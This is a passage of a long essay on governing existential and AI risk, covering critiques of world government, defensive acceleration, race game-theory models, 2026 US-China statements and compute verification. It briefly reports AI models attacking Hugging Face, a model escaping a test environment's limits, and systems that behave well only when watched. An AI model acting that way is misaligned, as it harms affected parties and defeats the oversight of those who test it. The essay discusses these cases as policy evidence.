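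He also questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous, since he had never seen data showing such a trend. His post quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of how many people different weapons could theoretically kill. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, a nuclear weapon scored about the same as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. This is an important exception, particularly for anything people can copy cheaply, such as software or a genetic sequence. Data on past weapons also cannot rule out a new kind. Hanson's point is better as a reply to people who say the trend is already visible.

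Hanson worries that extreme scenarios make bad policy, because some unlikely disasters would justify more global governance and others less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He prefers to improve the quality of governance before extending its reach, but he later saw a danger in this too. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing type would probably not last long, but that a more competent one with the wrong goals might prevent rivals while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

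Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would be a mistake even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true. Tabarrok assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, another technology that makes it harmless. This must be true if a civilisation that had discovered everything would be safe. On this assumption, disaster happens only when the antidote comes too late, so Tabarrok concludes that people should invent as widely and quickly as they can.

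The case for breadth is weaker than it looks. Suppose 100 technologies remain to be discovered in random order, including one weapon and its only antidote. If people discover them one at a time, the weapon has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. Discovering them ten at a time lowers that chance only to about 45 per cent, because the weapon and antidote will usually still arrive in different batches.

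Faster invention can make more difference. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody uses the weapon, and the antidote takes another ten years, the risk over that period is 40 per cent. Doubling the pace of invention would shorten the wait to five years and cut the risk to 23 per cent. This assumes that people could use the antidote as soon as it was invented. For Bostrom's example of a nuclear bomb that anyone can make, Tabarrok suggests blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles that let people live far apart. Either would mean rebuilding the world's cities, which could take decades however quickly scientists worked.

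Tabarrok also argues that a world government could prevent catastrophes only if it stayed in power, so it would have reason to suppress dissent and hold back any invention that might create a rival centre of wealth. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's own examples include a global authority with a nuclear arsenal and an AI system that watches everyone.

Even a world government that was not tyrannical might fail to prevent existential risks. Many states subsidise fossil fuels although the pollution harms their own citizens. They could stop, but the people who benefit from the subsidies have more influence than those who pay for them. Tabarrok sees no reason why a world government would resist such pressure better. Extinction is somewhat different, because it would kill the rulers and their supporters too. But an influential industry could still persuade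 a world government that its products were safe.

Bostrom replies to both critics that other reasons can outweigh his case for stronger governance. The strength of that case depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. For example, suppose that if the hypothesis is true, devastation is certain without a world government, and a world government would prevent it half the time. Suppose also that forming a world government adds 25 percentage points to the risk of a lasting tyranny, in line with Caplan's guess. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a world government is worth having only if the hypothesis is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. If forming one adds only 5 points to the risk of tyranny, a probability above 10 per cent is enough.

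Bostrom does not claim that a world government would pass this test, but the critics have not ruled out that some stronger form of governance would.

### Defence in place of prohibition

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin proposed a different approach, which he called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a computer network for payments and programs that has no central operator. Unchained quotes his complaint that people on both sides of the AI debate keep making plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He would instead speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them.

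The approach assumes that some technologies help defenders more than attackers and people can identify these technologies early enough to favour them. Buterin also expects easier defence to produce better governments. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted island powers, which tended to value trade and freedom, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. Britain and Japan only partly fit this contrast, since both were island powers that conquered large empires.

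Pandemic defence is one of the most promising cases. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If cleaner indoor air prevents half of these infections, and masks and early testing prevent 40 per cent of the rest, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. Air filters work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified yet, and a school or office can install them without a treaty or any monitoring of laboratories. Vaccines can add protection later, once scientists have identified the pathogen.

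Defences like these also reduce the temptation to free ride. A country that cleans its indoor air protects its own people first, whatever its neighbours do, and also has fewer cases of ordinary flu. If an outbreak begins in a country with poor defences, better-prepared countries can still contain it within their own borders. Surveillance of laboratories lacks this advantage, because one unsupervised laboratory could put every country at risk.

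The same measures might not be enough against an engineered disease. If each case led to twelve others, the measures would reduce that to 3.6, and the outbreak would keep growing. People would have to prevent about 92 per cent of infections to stop it. Stronger filters and better masks might achieve this, but they would cost more, and someone else would have to pay for them in places that could not afford them.

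*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) also objects that people can often use a technology independently but not make it independently. Small groups can buy and use solar panels, but only large organisations can manufacture them. A community that relied on vaccines would likewise depend on a few factories and on the governments that controlled their exports. Decentralised defence therefore needs open trade, but countries tend to restrict trade in a crisis, as many did when they limited exports of masks and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

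Defence is much harder against nuclear weapons, because a single missile that gets through can destroy a city. A missile shield can also look like preparation for an attack, since it could let a country strike first without fearing retaliation. Defences against superintelligence are even harder to plan, because nobody knows what it could do.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) takes this worry to its extreme in *The Case for Tyranny*. Technology that is more powerful for good purposes is usually more powerful for bad ones. If this continues, he argues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. This is uncomfortable for opponents of central power, because better defences would not be enough and somebody would have to stop people from attacking. But his conclusion depends on defences failing to keep pace, and the scientific progress that made biological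 weapons more dangerous also produced vaccines and filters.

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Buterin wrote that people would have to slow down bad technologies as well as accelerate good ones. His first choice is to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

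Under this "soft pause", large-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The approval would cover all such hardware, so nobody could use it to shut down a rival and carry on alone. That is an advantage over Plan A, where each country could destroy particular data centres. However, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's leading AI by refusing to sign, so the most cautious body would decide whether it ran. Buterin's plan would create global control over AI, but with far narrower powers than a world government would have.

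### Many overlapping institutions

In polycentric governance, many authorities of different sizes make rules for the same problem, with considerable independence from one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, developed the idea partly by studying the police in American cities. In the 1970s many reformers wanted to merge small police departments into large ones. Ostrom and her colleagues found that the best size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized departments usually served residents at least as well as large ones, but larger organisations were better at specialised work such as running crime laboratories.

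She later applied the idea to climate change. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she argued that cities, companies and countries did not have to wait for a global treaty, because many ways of cutting emissions also have local benefits, such as cleaner air. They could try different policies and learn from one another. Ostrom did not think local action was a substitute for a global agreement. She warned that some places would free ride and that polluting industries might move to wherever the rules were loosest.

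Some work on existential risk suits this approach. Countries can try different ways of monitoring outbreaks and copy the best one. Several governments can also test the same AI model independently, which makes it more likely that one of them will notice a fault. But the approach depends on learning from mistakes, which is impossible after an extinction. Companies could also move dangerous research to the country with the weakest rules, as polluters do. Where one reckless party could endanger everyone, a single careless authority could allow a catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

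Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, used similar ideas to argue against global control of AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) asks whether global controls might create even larger existential risks than AI does. He thinks they would not work, because many countries would never give up advanced AI while their adversaries were developing it. He also thinks they would be unwise, because they could block technologies that protect people from other dangers, give governments an excuse for mass surveillance, and create hostility between countries.

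These objections partly offset each other. A global regulator that few countries would obey is unlikely to become a tyranny. It could still do harm, for instance by holding back only the countries that followed its rules. Tabarrok gives the example of a cheaper method of enriching uranium with lasers. A ban would mainly stop companies that wanted to use it for nuclear power, while a government that wanted a bomb would ignore it. A ban therefore needs some way to detect and punish violators, which is the power these critics distrust.

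Thierer accepts many looser kinds of cooperation. He wants governments, developers and professional bodies to talk constantly, and he supports international agreements on some malicious uses of AI. Small groups of countries could act where a worldwide agreement is out of reach. He also favours "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms that courts don't enforce. Such arrangements can spread good safety practices quickly among developers who already want them, but they give little protection against a government or company that sees an advantage in ignoring them. Thierer responds that the United States should also match its adversaries' capabilities, but if they reason the same way, the result is an arms race.

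### Whether a narrow treaty has the same dangers

Caplan's argument applies much less to a treaty on AI or biological weapons than to a world state. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its members keep their own armies, borders and political systems. A dictatorship among them could still lose a war, its citizens could still flee, and its future leaders could still see how freer countries lived. According to Caplan, these three possibilities limited past tyrannies.

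A treaty could still move the world towards a global regime. Once governments have built a system to monitor data centres or laboratories, they can extend it to other purposes at little extra cost. Critics have some reason to expect pressure for more, because Bostrom thinks that limited measures would cover only some dangers and that only fundamental changes might stabilise civilisation in general. According to Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan warns about any movement towards world government, not just its completion.

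Some non-libertarians share this concern. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against existential risk will do more harm than good. It argues that it is very dangerous to give a tiny minority, whether officials or the researchers who advise them, special influence over humanity's fate. It proposes more democratic control over which risks to take and how to reduce them. This would make a global regime harder to misuse, but might also make it slower to act in an emergency.

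Even Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of dangerous technologies could do a good deal, and he notes that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons. But he would rather international bodies focus on developing protective technologies, because a mistaken subsidy does less damage than a mistaken ban. Somin likewise argues in *Why We Don't Need World Government to Solve the World's Problems* that a problem too large for any one country doesn't necessarily require a world government.

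Members could keep a treaty narrow by limiting it to a short list of activities, denying it an armed force, keeping the right to leave, and letting it expire unless they renew it. Finke's proposal for a five-year agreement on AI has some of these features. But these safeguards also make a treaty weaker against a determined cheat. A government that can leave at four months' notice is unlikely to lose its independence, but it can use those months to prepare for a race.

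## Whether rivals gain from mutual restraint

A government that is free to leave a treaty will stay only if restraint looks better than racing. Game theorists have used simple models of this choice to show how hostility, secrecy and beliefs about risk can make a race more or less dangerous. The numbers in these models are not forecasts.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

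A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because the gap in capability between teams is usually too wide for a reckless team to close.

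In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so all of them choose the same level of safety. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. Its AI is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

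*s* = µ/(*en*), and risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, but it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. Trust alone would not produce that outcome, because a team whose rival took full precautions would still gain by taking slightly fewer itself. This is much like a prisoner's dilemma. If enmity fell to 0.5, neither team would want to reduce its precautions.

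Knowledge changes these results. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the stronger it is, so the danger comes from races in which every team is weak. If all the capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and two equal teams take no precautions at all. These are the risks of disaster when µ = 1.5:

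| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, but not always. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to be careful and still win. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

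Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Teams could also agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. In the model, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, but a government can hardly avoid knowing how capable its own developers are.

### When openness makes a race safer

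In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They considered two states and let *k* stand for a state's capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability:

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m*, called the "decisiveness" of the race, measures how reliably the better performer wins. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5 and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of the earlier model.

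More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state is more likely to win by cutting corners on safety. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When capabilities are public, a weak state can see that it is too far behind to catch up, which makes the race calmer, but two close rivals can see that a small sacrifice of safety would put one of them ahead. In the main illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

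The two models therefore give different results for openness between bitter rivals that know their own strength. *Racing to the Precipice* finds secrecy safer at maximum enmity, while in the later model it is safer only if the race is also highly decisive. This matters for Plan A, which would require training centres to publish their methods. Such openness would be most dangerous late in a close race, once everyone knew what worked. However, neither model includes an agreement, under which information can also let each side see whether the other is complying and respond if it is not.

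The history of the atomic bomb fits the idea that certainty makes a race more dangerous. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The Americans later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

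A state that wrongly believes it is behind may also race harder. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. This is good evidence that secrecy can speed up an arms race, but weaker evidence about the model's main concern, that developers will neglect safety.

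Both models begin by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is doubtful for AI because a developer in second place could also lose control of a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. Each state then receives less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less. This is the free-rider problem again, with safety as the public good. In the two-team example above, if both teams' precautions affected the risk equally, each would choose half as much safety and the risk would rise from 25 to 62.5 per cent.

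A large lead does not necessarily reduce the risk either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe research in which a wider gap increases the risk if enmity is high. A clear American lead might therefore discourage China from taking risks if it mainly wanted commercial success, but make it more reckless if it feared subjugation.

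A leader could instead offer its rival benefits for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. In the paper's model, such a pact can sometimes last without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. This resembles the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China, but the leader would need to offer it while the rival could still refuse.

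### How values and beliefs decide the game

Race models usually represent how careful a competitor will be, not whether it will compete at all. Whether a government competes depends on what it wants, as an invented example can show. Two governments must each decide whether to advance to superintelligence or hold back. A government values survival at *Y* and control of the future at *Z*. The two share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 0 if neither advances, 0.3 if one does and 0.4 if both do.

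The table gives the payoffs for three invented governments, each facing a rival with the same values.

| | Ambitious: *Y* = 1, *Z* = 4 | Mixed: *Y* = 2, *Z* = 2 | Cautious: *Y* = 4, *Z* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back: *Y* + *Z*/2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| It advances alone: 0.7(*Y* + *Z*) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Both advance: 0.6(*Y* + *Z*/2) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| It waits while the rival advances: 0.7*Y* | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
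| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Ambitious governments race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back, but 3.5 if it advances alone. If its rival advances, it gets 1.8 by racing and 0.7 by holding back. A promise to hold back does not change these payoffs, but a penalty might. If lost trade or sabotaged data centres reduced the payoff from advancing alone by more than 0.5, a government would do better to hold back as long as its rival did.

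A mixed government does not want to cheat a rival that holds back, but it would race if it expected the rival to advance. It should hold back only if it sees at least a two in three chance that the rival will too. That takes far more trust than in Katzke and Futerman's illustration, where a one in nine chance is enough. Two mixed governments could therefore race out of distrust alone, even if neither wanted to dominate the other. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* feared something like this and warned that the rivalry could drive humanity "off a cliff".

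A cautious government holds back even if its rival advances, because racing would make a catastrophe more likely and gain it little. But holding back does not protect it from an ambitious rival. In that case it gets 2.8, the rival gets 3.5, and everyone faces a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. A mixed government facing the same rival would race, which would raise the risk to 40 per cent.

With these risks, a government prefers to hold back when its rival does if it values control no more than one and a half times as much as survival. It prefers to hold back even when its rival advances if it values control no more than a third as much as survival.

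Beliefs about risk matter as much as values. Suppose the mixed government puts the risk at only 10 per cent if one side advances and 15 per cent if both do. Advancing alone is then worth 3.6, a race 2.55 and waiting 1.8, so the government faces a prisoner's dilemma although its values have not changed. If an ambitious government put the risks at 50 and 60 per cent, advancing alone would be worth only 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, and the game would become a stag hunt.

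Some governments might prefer a race to mutual restraint. In the table, every government prefers restraint, partly because a race gives each side only an even chance of control. But an ambitious government that puts the risk of a race at 10 per cent would prefer racing to an agreement that shares control equally if it thought its chance of gaining control was above about 58 per cent. Reassuring this government about its rival would not change its preference. It would sign only if it came to see the race as more dangerous or its own victory as less likely, or if the agreement gave it more than half of the control.

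Countries with no hope of winning the race gain no control in any outcome, so they should want the leaders to hold back, unless the limits also deprive them of useful AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan raised a similar concern at the UN Security Council, saying that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology.

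### What American and Chinese statements suggest

Chinese officials have described the loss of human control over AI in some detail. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a safety framework from September 2024, which included the risk that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects his speech with other official Chinese statements.

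In November, 青原 (2026) gave a stronger warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay says leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

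Chinese leaders could believe all of this and still want to advance. The essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. A shorter article drawn from the essay, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), recommends firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment. It proposes that countries first cooperate on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. State media have taken different positions on speed. A February commentary, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), recommended slowing down to lay a foundation for safety, but in September the Global Times, another state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls for slower development as a Cold War tactic.

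President Donald Trump has been more openly opposed to limits. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Roytburg notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two countries agreed on a channel of this kind.

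The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hurt innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That rule would not prevent either government from racing to superintelligence.

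These statements show that both governments see some danger, but not how either weighs mutual restraint against getting ahead. Neither has published a probability of catastrophe or promised to stop advancing if the other does. Each government's position also serves its own interests, since warnings about control make China look responsible to other countries and the United States has a lead to protect.

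It also matters whether officials fear AI itself or the country that controls it. In September China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger important Chinese computer systems. Fear of a rival's AI gives a country reason to build more of its own, which increases the value of control in the example, whereas both sides have reason to hold back if they fear that any superintelligence might escape its makers. The 青原 essay contains both kinds of concern, warning about human survival but also blaming export controls by "certain countries" for damaging trust between the great powers.

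Sacrifices would be better evidence than speeches that a government sees a stag hunt. China issued guidelines in May requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and stopping harmful behaviour. The guidelines place some burden on Chinese companies but do not prevent them from building more capable models. A government that really saw a stag hunt might offer to slow its own leading developers if its rival did the same, and let the rival check that it had done so.

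### Evidence that could change minds

Accidents can make the danger seem less theoretical. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, 钟言 (2026) argued in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, that the incident showed loss of control was a real risk. But the commentary blamed America's market-driven approach for paying too little attention to safety, and concluded that countries should govern AI better without giving it up. An accident in one country may therefore convince its rival that AI is dangerous only when the wrong people control it.

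A government can less easily blame a rival's carelessness for accidents involving its own developers. In August, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If similar failures keep occurring in both countries under careful supervision, it will be harder for either government to blame the other's carelessness.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, worries that governments will care more about a rival's supremacy than about losing control of AI, because war between states is familiar and loss of control may seem speculative until it happens. He thinks a treaty can succeed only if governments truly understand their common interest in avoiding extinction, and he recommends more research on the risks and shared scientific reviews. The economics writer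 Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, also argues that sceptics and China need to be properly scared.

Warnings from American companies may not be enough to persuade China, as the Global Times response shows. Experiments that Chinese scientists could repeat on Chinese models would be more convincing. For example, researchers in both countries could test whether a system that behaves well under supervision pursues other goals when there are no signs of monitoring. Finding such behavior would make the danger harder to dismiss as a foreign tactic, though it would not show how likely extinction is.

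Good news about safety could make cooperation harder. If research persuaded the mixed government that the risks had fallen from 30 and 40 per cent to 10 and 15, its game would change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. Two such governments that might have trusted each other enough to hold back, with no risk of catastrophe, would now race and accept a 15 per cent risk. Progress on alignment is still valuable because it makes a race less deadly if one was going to happen anyway, but partial progress could weaken support for an agreement while the danger was still large.

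Evidence about the value of winning also matters. If governments accepted Fearon's argument that nuclear forces could survive a superintelligence, they would value winning less. That would lower *Z* in the example, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### States, leaders and companies

So far each government has had a single set of values, but a country's leaders and its public may want different things. Suppose the public values survival and control at 2 each, while the president values control at 4. With the original risks, the public is in a stag hunt. The president would get 4 from mutual restraint and 4.2 from advancing alone, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma and might break an agreement that his citizens would prefer to keep.

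Leaders could value control more than the public does, because they would be the ones to exercise it or because they want to be remembered for winning. They could also be more cautious than the public if they feared that a general or a company would use superintelligence to replace them. A state's interest in survival is therefore not enough to predict what its leader will do.

Officials in the same government may also disagree about the facts. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* notes that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders can judge the same uncertainty differently. A precaution that seems reasonable to a planner may look like aggression abroad. Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether the contrast between Trump's public statements and Bessent's private proposal reflects this kind of internal disagreement or a deliberate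 decision to talk privately while sounding tough in public.

Companies have a different problem, because a developer keeps the profit from going ahead while everyone shares the danger. Bengio compares the risk from AI to pollution for this reason. A company that causes a catastrophe can lose only what it has, however many people die. Its managers would die too, but they may convince themselves that their own methods are safe.

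American companies do not all want the same policy. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called before the September summit for both countries to pace AI development, but that neither president seemed interested. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Security Council that his company had slowed down before and would do so again. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not share the two executives' view. Companies may also have commercial reasons for the rules they support. Roytburg points out that a few rich developers could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and that companies selling closed models might benefit if the rules made open ones harder to release.

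Chinese developers are not waiting for an agreement between the two governments. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that the leaders of Chinese labs talk openly about self-improving AI. They seem to him to take human-level AI seriously but to have thought less about superintelligence. If so, they may expect large commercial gains and little risk of extinction, the beliefs most likely to produce a race.

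A government can change what its own companies gain from racing, for example by making them pay for damage or requiring a licence for dangerous training runs. It can do this without a foreign partner, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should. Domestic rules would slow a race between American companies but would not remove the US government's temptation to race against China. No higher authority can penalize both governments, so they would have to agree on penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from cheating.

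## Whether cheating can be detected in time

A penalty for cheating works only if other governments are likely to discover a violation while they can still respond. An agreement on AI therefore needs verification, a way for parties to check that others are complying. The checks must work within the response window, the time a party has to act on a rival's breakout before it becomes decisive.

### Finding the chips

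AI chips are the easiest thing to check. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Each government would declare its chips and data centres, and inspectors would compare the declaration with other evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists sources such as customs data, large financial transactions, electricity use and visits to chip factories. If factory records showed that a million chips had gone to a country that declared only 960,000, its government would have to account for the other 40,000.

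Outsiders can also look for data centres. The research group Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then uses building permits and company statements to estimate their computing power (*Methodology*). But public evidence misses a great deal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed over 500 systems and estimated that they made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Inspectors should do much better, but only if companies give them complete sales records.

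Plan A's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips depends on such records. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Nobody has tested the estimate by trying to count the chips. Even if it is right, a country with ten million chips could still have 150,000 that inspectors had missed. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

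Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes Astral Codex Ten's description of the proposed agreement as "trustless". Friedman argues that governments would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all have important chip or equipment companies, and Friedman expects them to bargain over their cooperation. Good records would reduce the need for trust between the United States and China, but would make both depend on other countries.

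Keeping track of chips need not involve watching ordinary people. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it to American controls on addictive medicines and argues that the extra paperwork would fall on chip factories and the largest data-centre companies. Checking what people do with the chips is more intrusive.

### Checking what data centres do

The same data centre can answer customers' questions, which an agreement would probably allow, or train a more capable model, which it might ban. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that broad totals, such as the amount of computation that went into training, would reveal too little to catch a secret project. Inspectors would need to check individual computing jobs, preferably without reading private data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on one such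 design, combines recordings of network traffic with random checks. A full system could work as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data that enters and leaves each group of chips.
2. The data centre's owner gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of its records, which will no longer match if anyone alters the records later.
3. Inspectors pick a few jobs at random.
4. A separate, secure computer repeats those jobs and compares the results with the recorded ones.

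Random checks are much better at catching large violations than small ones. If inspectors repeat one job in a million, they have a more than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified job when an owner has falsified the records of five million, but only about a 10 per cent chance when the owner has falsified 100,000. This is encouraging for limits on leading models, because training one takes an enormous amount of computation.

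The system would also have to avoid frequent false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every day and each check had a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting a violation, they would get a false alarm about every ten days. Governments would need a way to investigate alarms calmly, or they might mistake an equipment fault for a breakout.

Most of this technology is still at an early stage. Amodo, a hardware design firm, is building a pilot of the recording and repetition system on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people planned further work, and says the field is beginning to develop. The *Plan A* team's list of further research says some work on adapting data centres is under way but more is needed. The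 think tank IFP still only recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Estimates of how long the work would take are fairly short. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the monitoring technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concluded that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, if governments had special hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. But Friedman reports that Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspections, leaks of secrets and large-scale monitoring as "not started or not on track". The scenario allows about three years between early prototypes and worldwide enforcement. Enforcement would also require devices that work on one rack to work on millions of chips, whose owners may want them to fail.

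Governments could shorten the delay by preparing before they agree on limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. It recommends developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and starting an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to fill its gaps quickly once governments want to. This preparation would help even a government that doubts an agreement will come, because it would not have to wait years for inspections if it changed its mind.

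### Checking research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban some AI research as well as limit compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 measures that could help enforce such a ban. Enforcing one is much harder than counting chips, because developing an important idea may take only a few people and a small experiment.

Scher cites a study that found that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The draft agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

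Testing an idea properly may take a lot of computing power. Many methods work well in small experiments but fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought about 90 per cent of progress in methods depended on scale. A secret group might therefore have many good ideas but be unable to tell which would improve a leading model.

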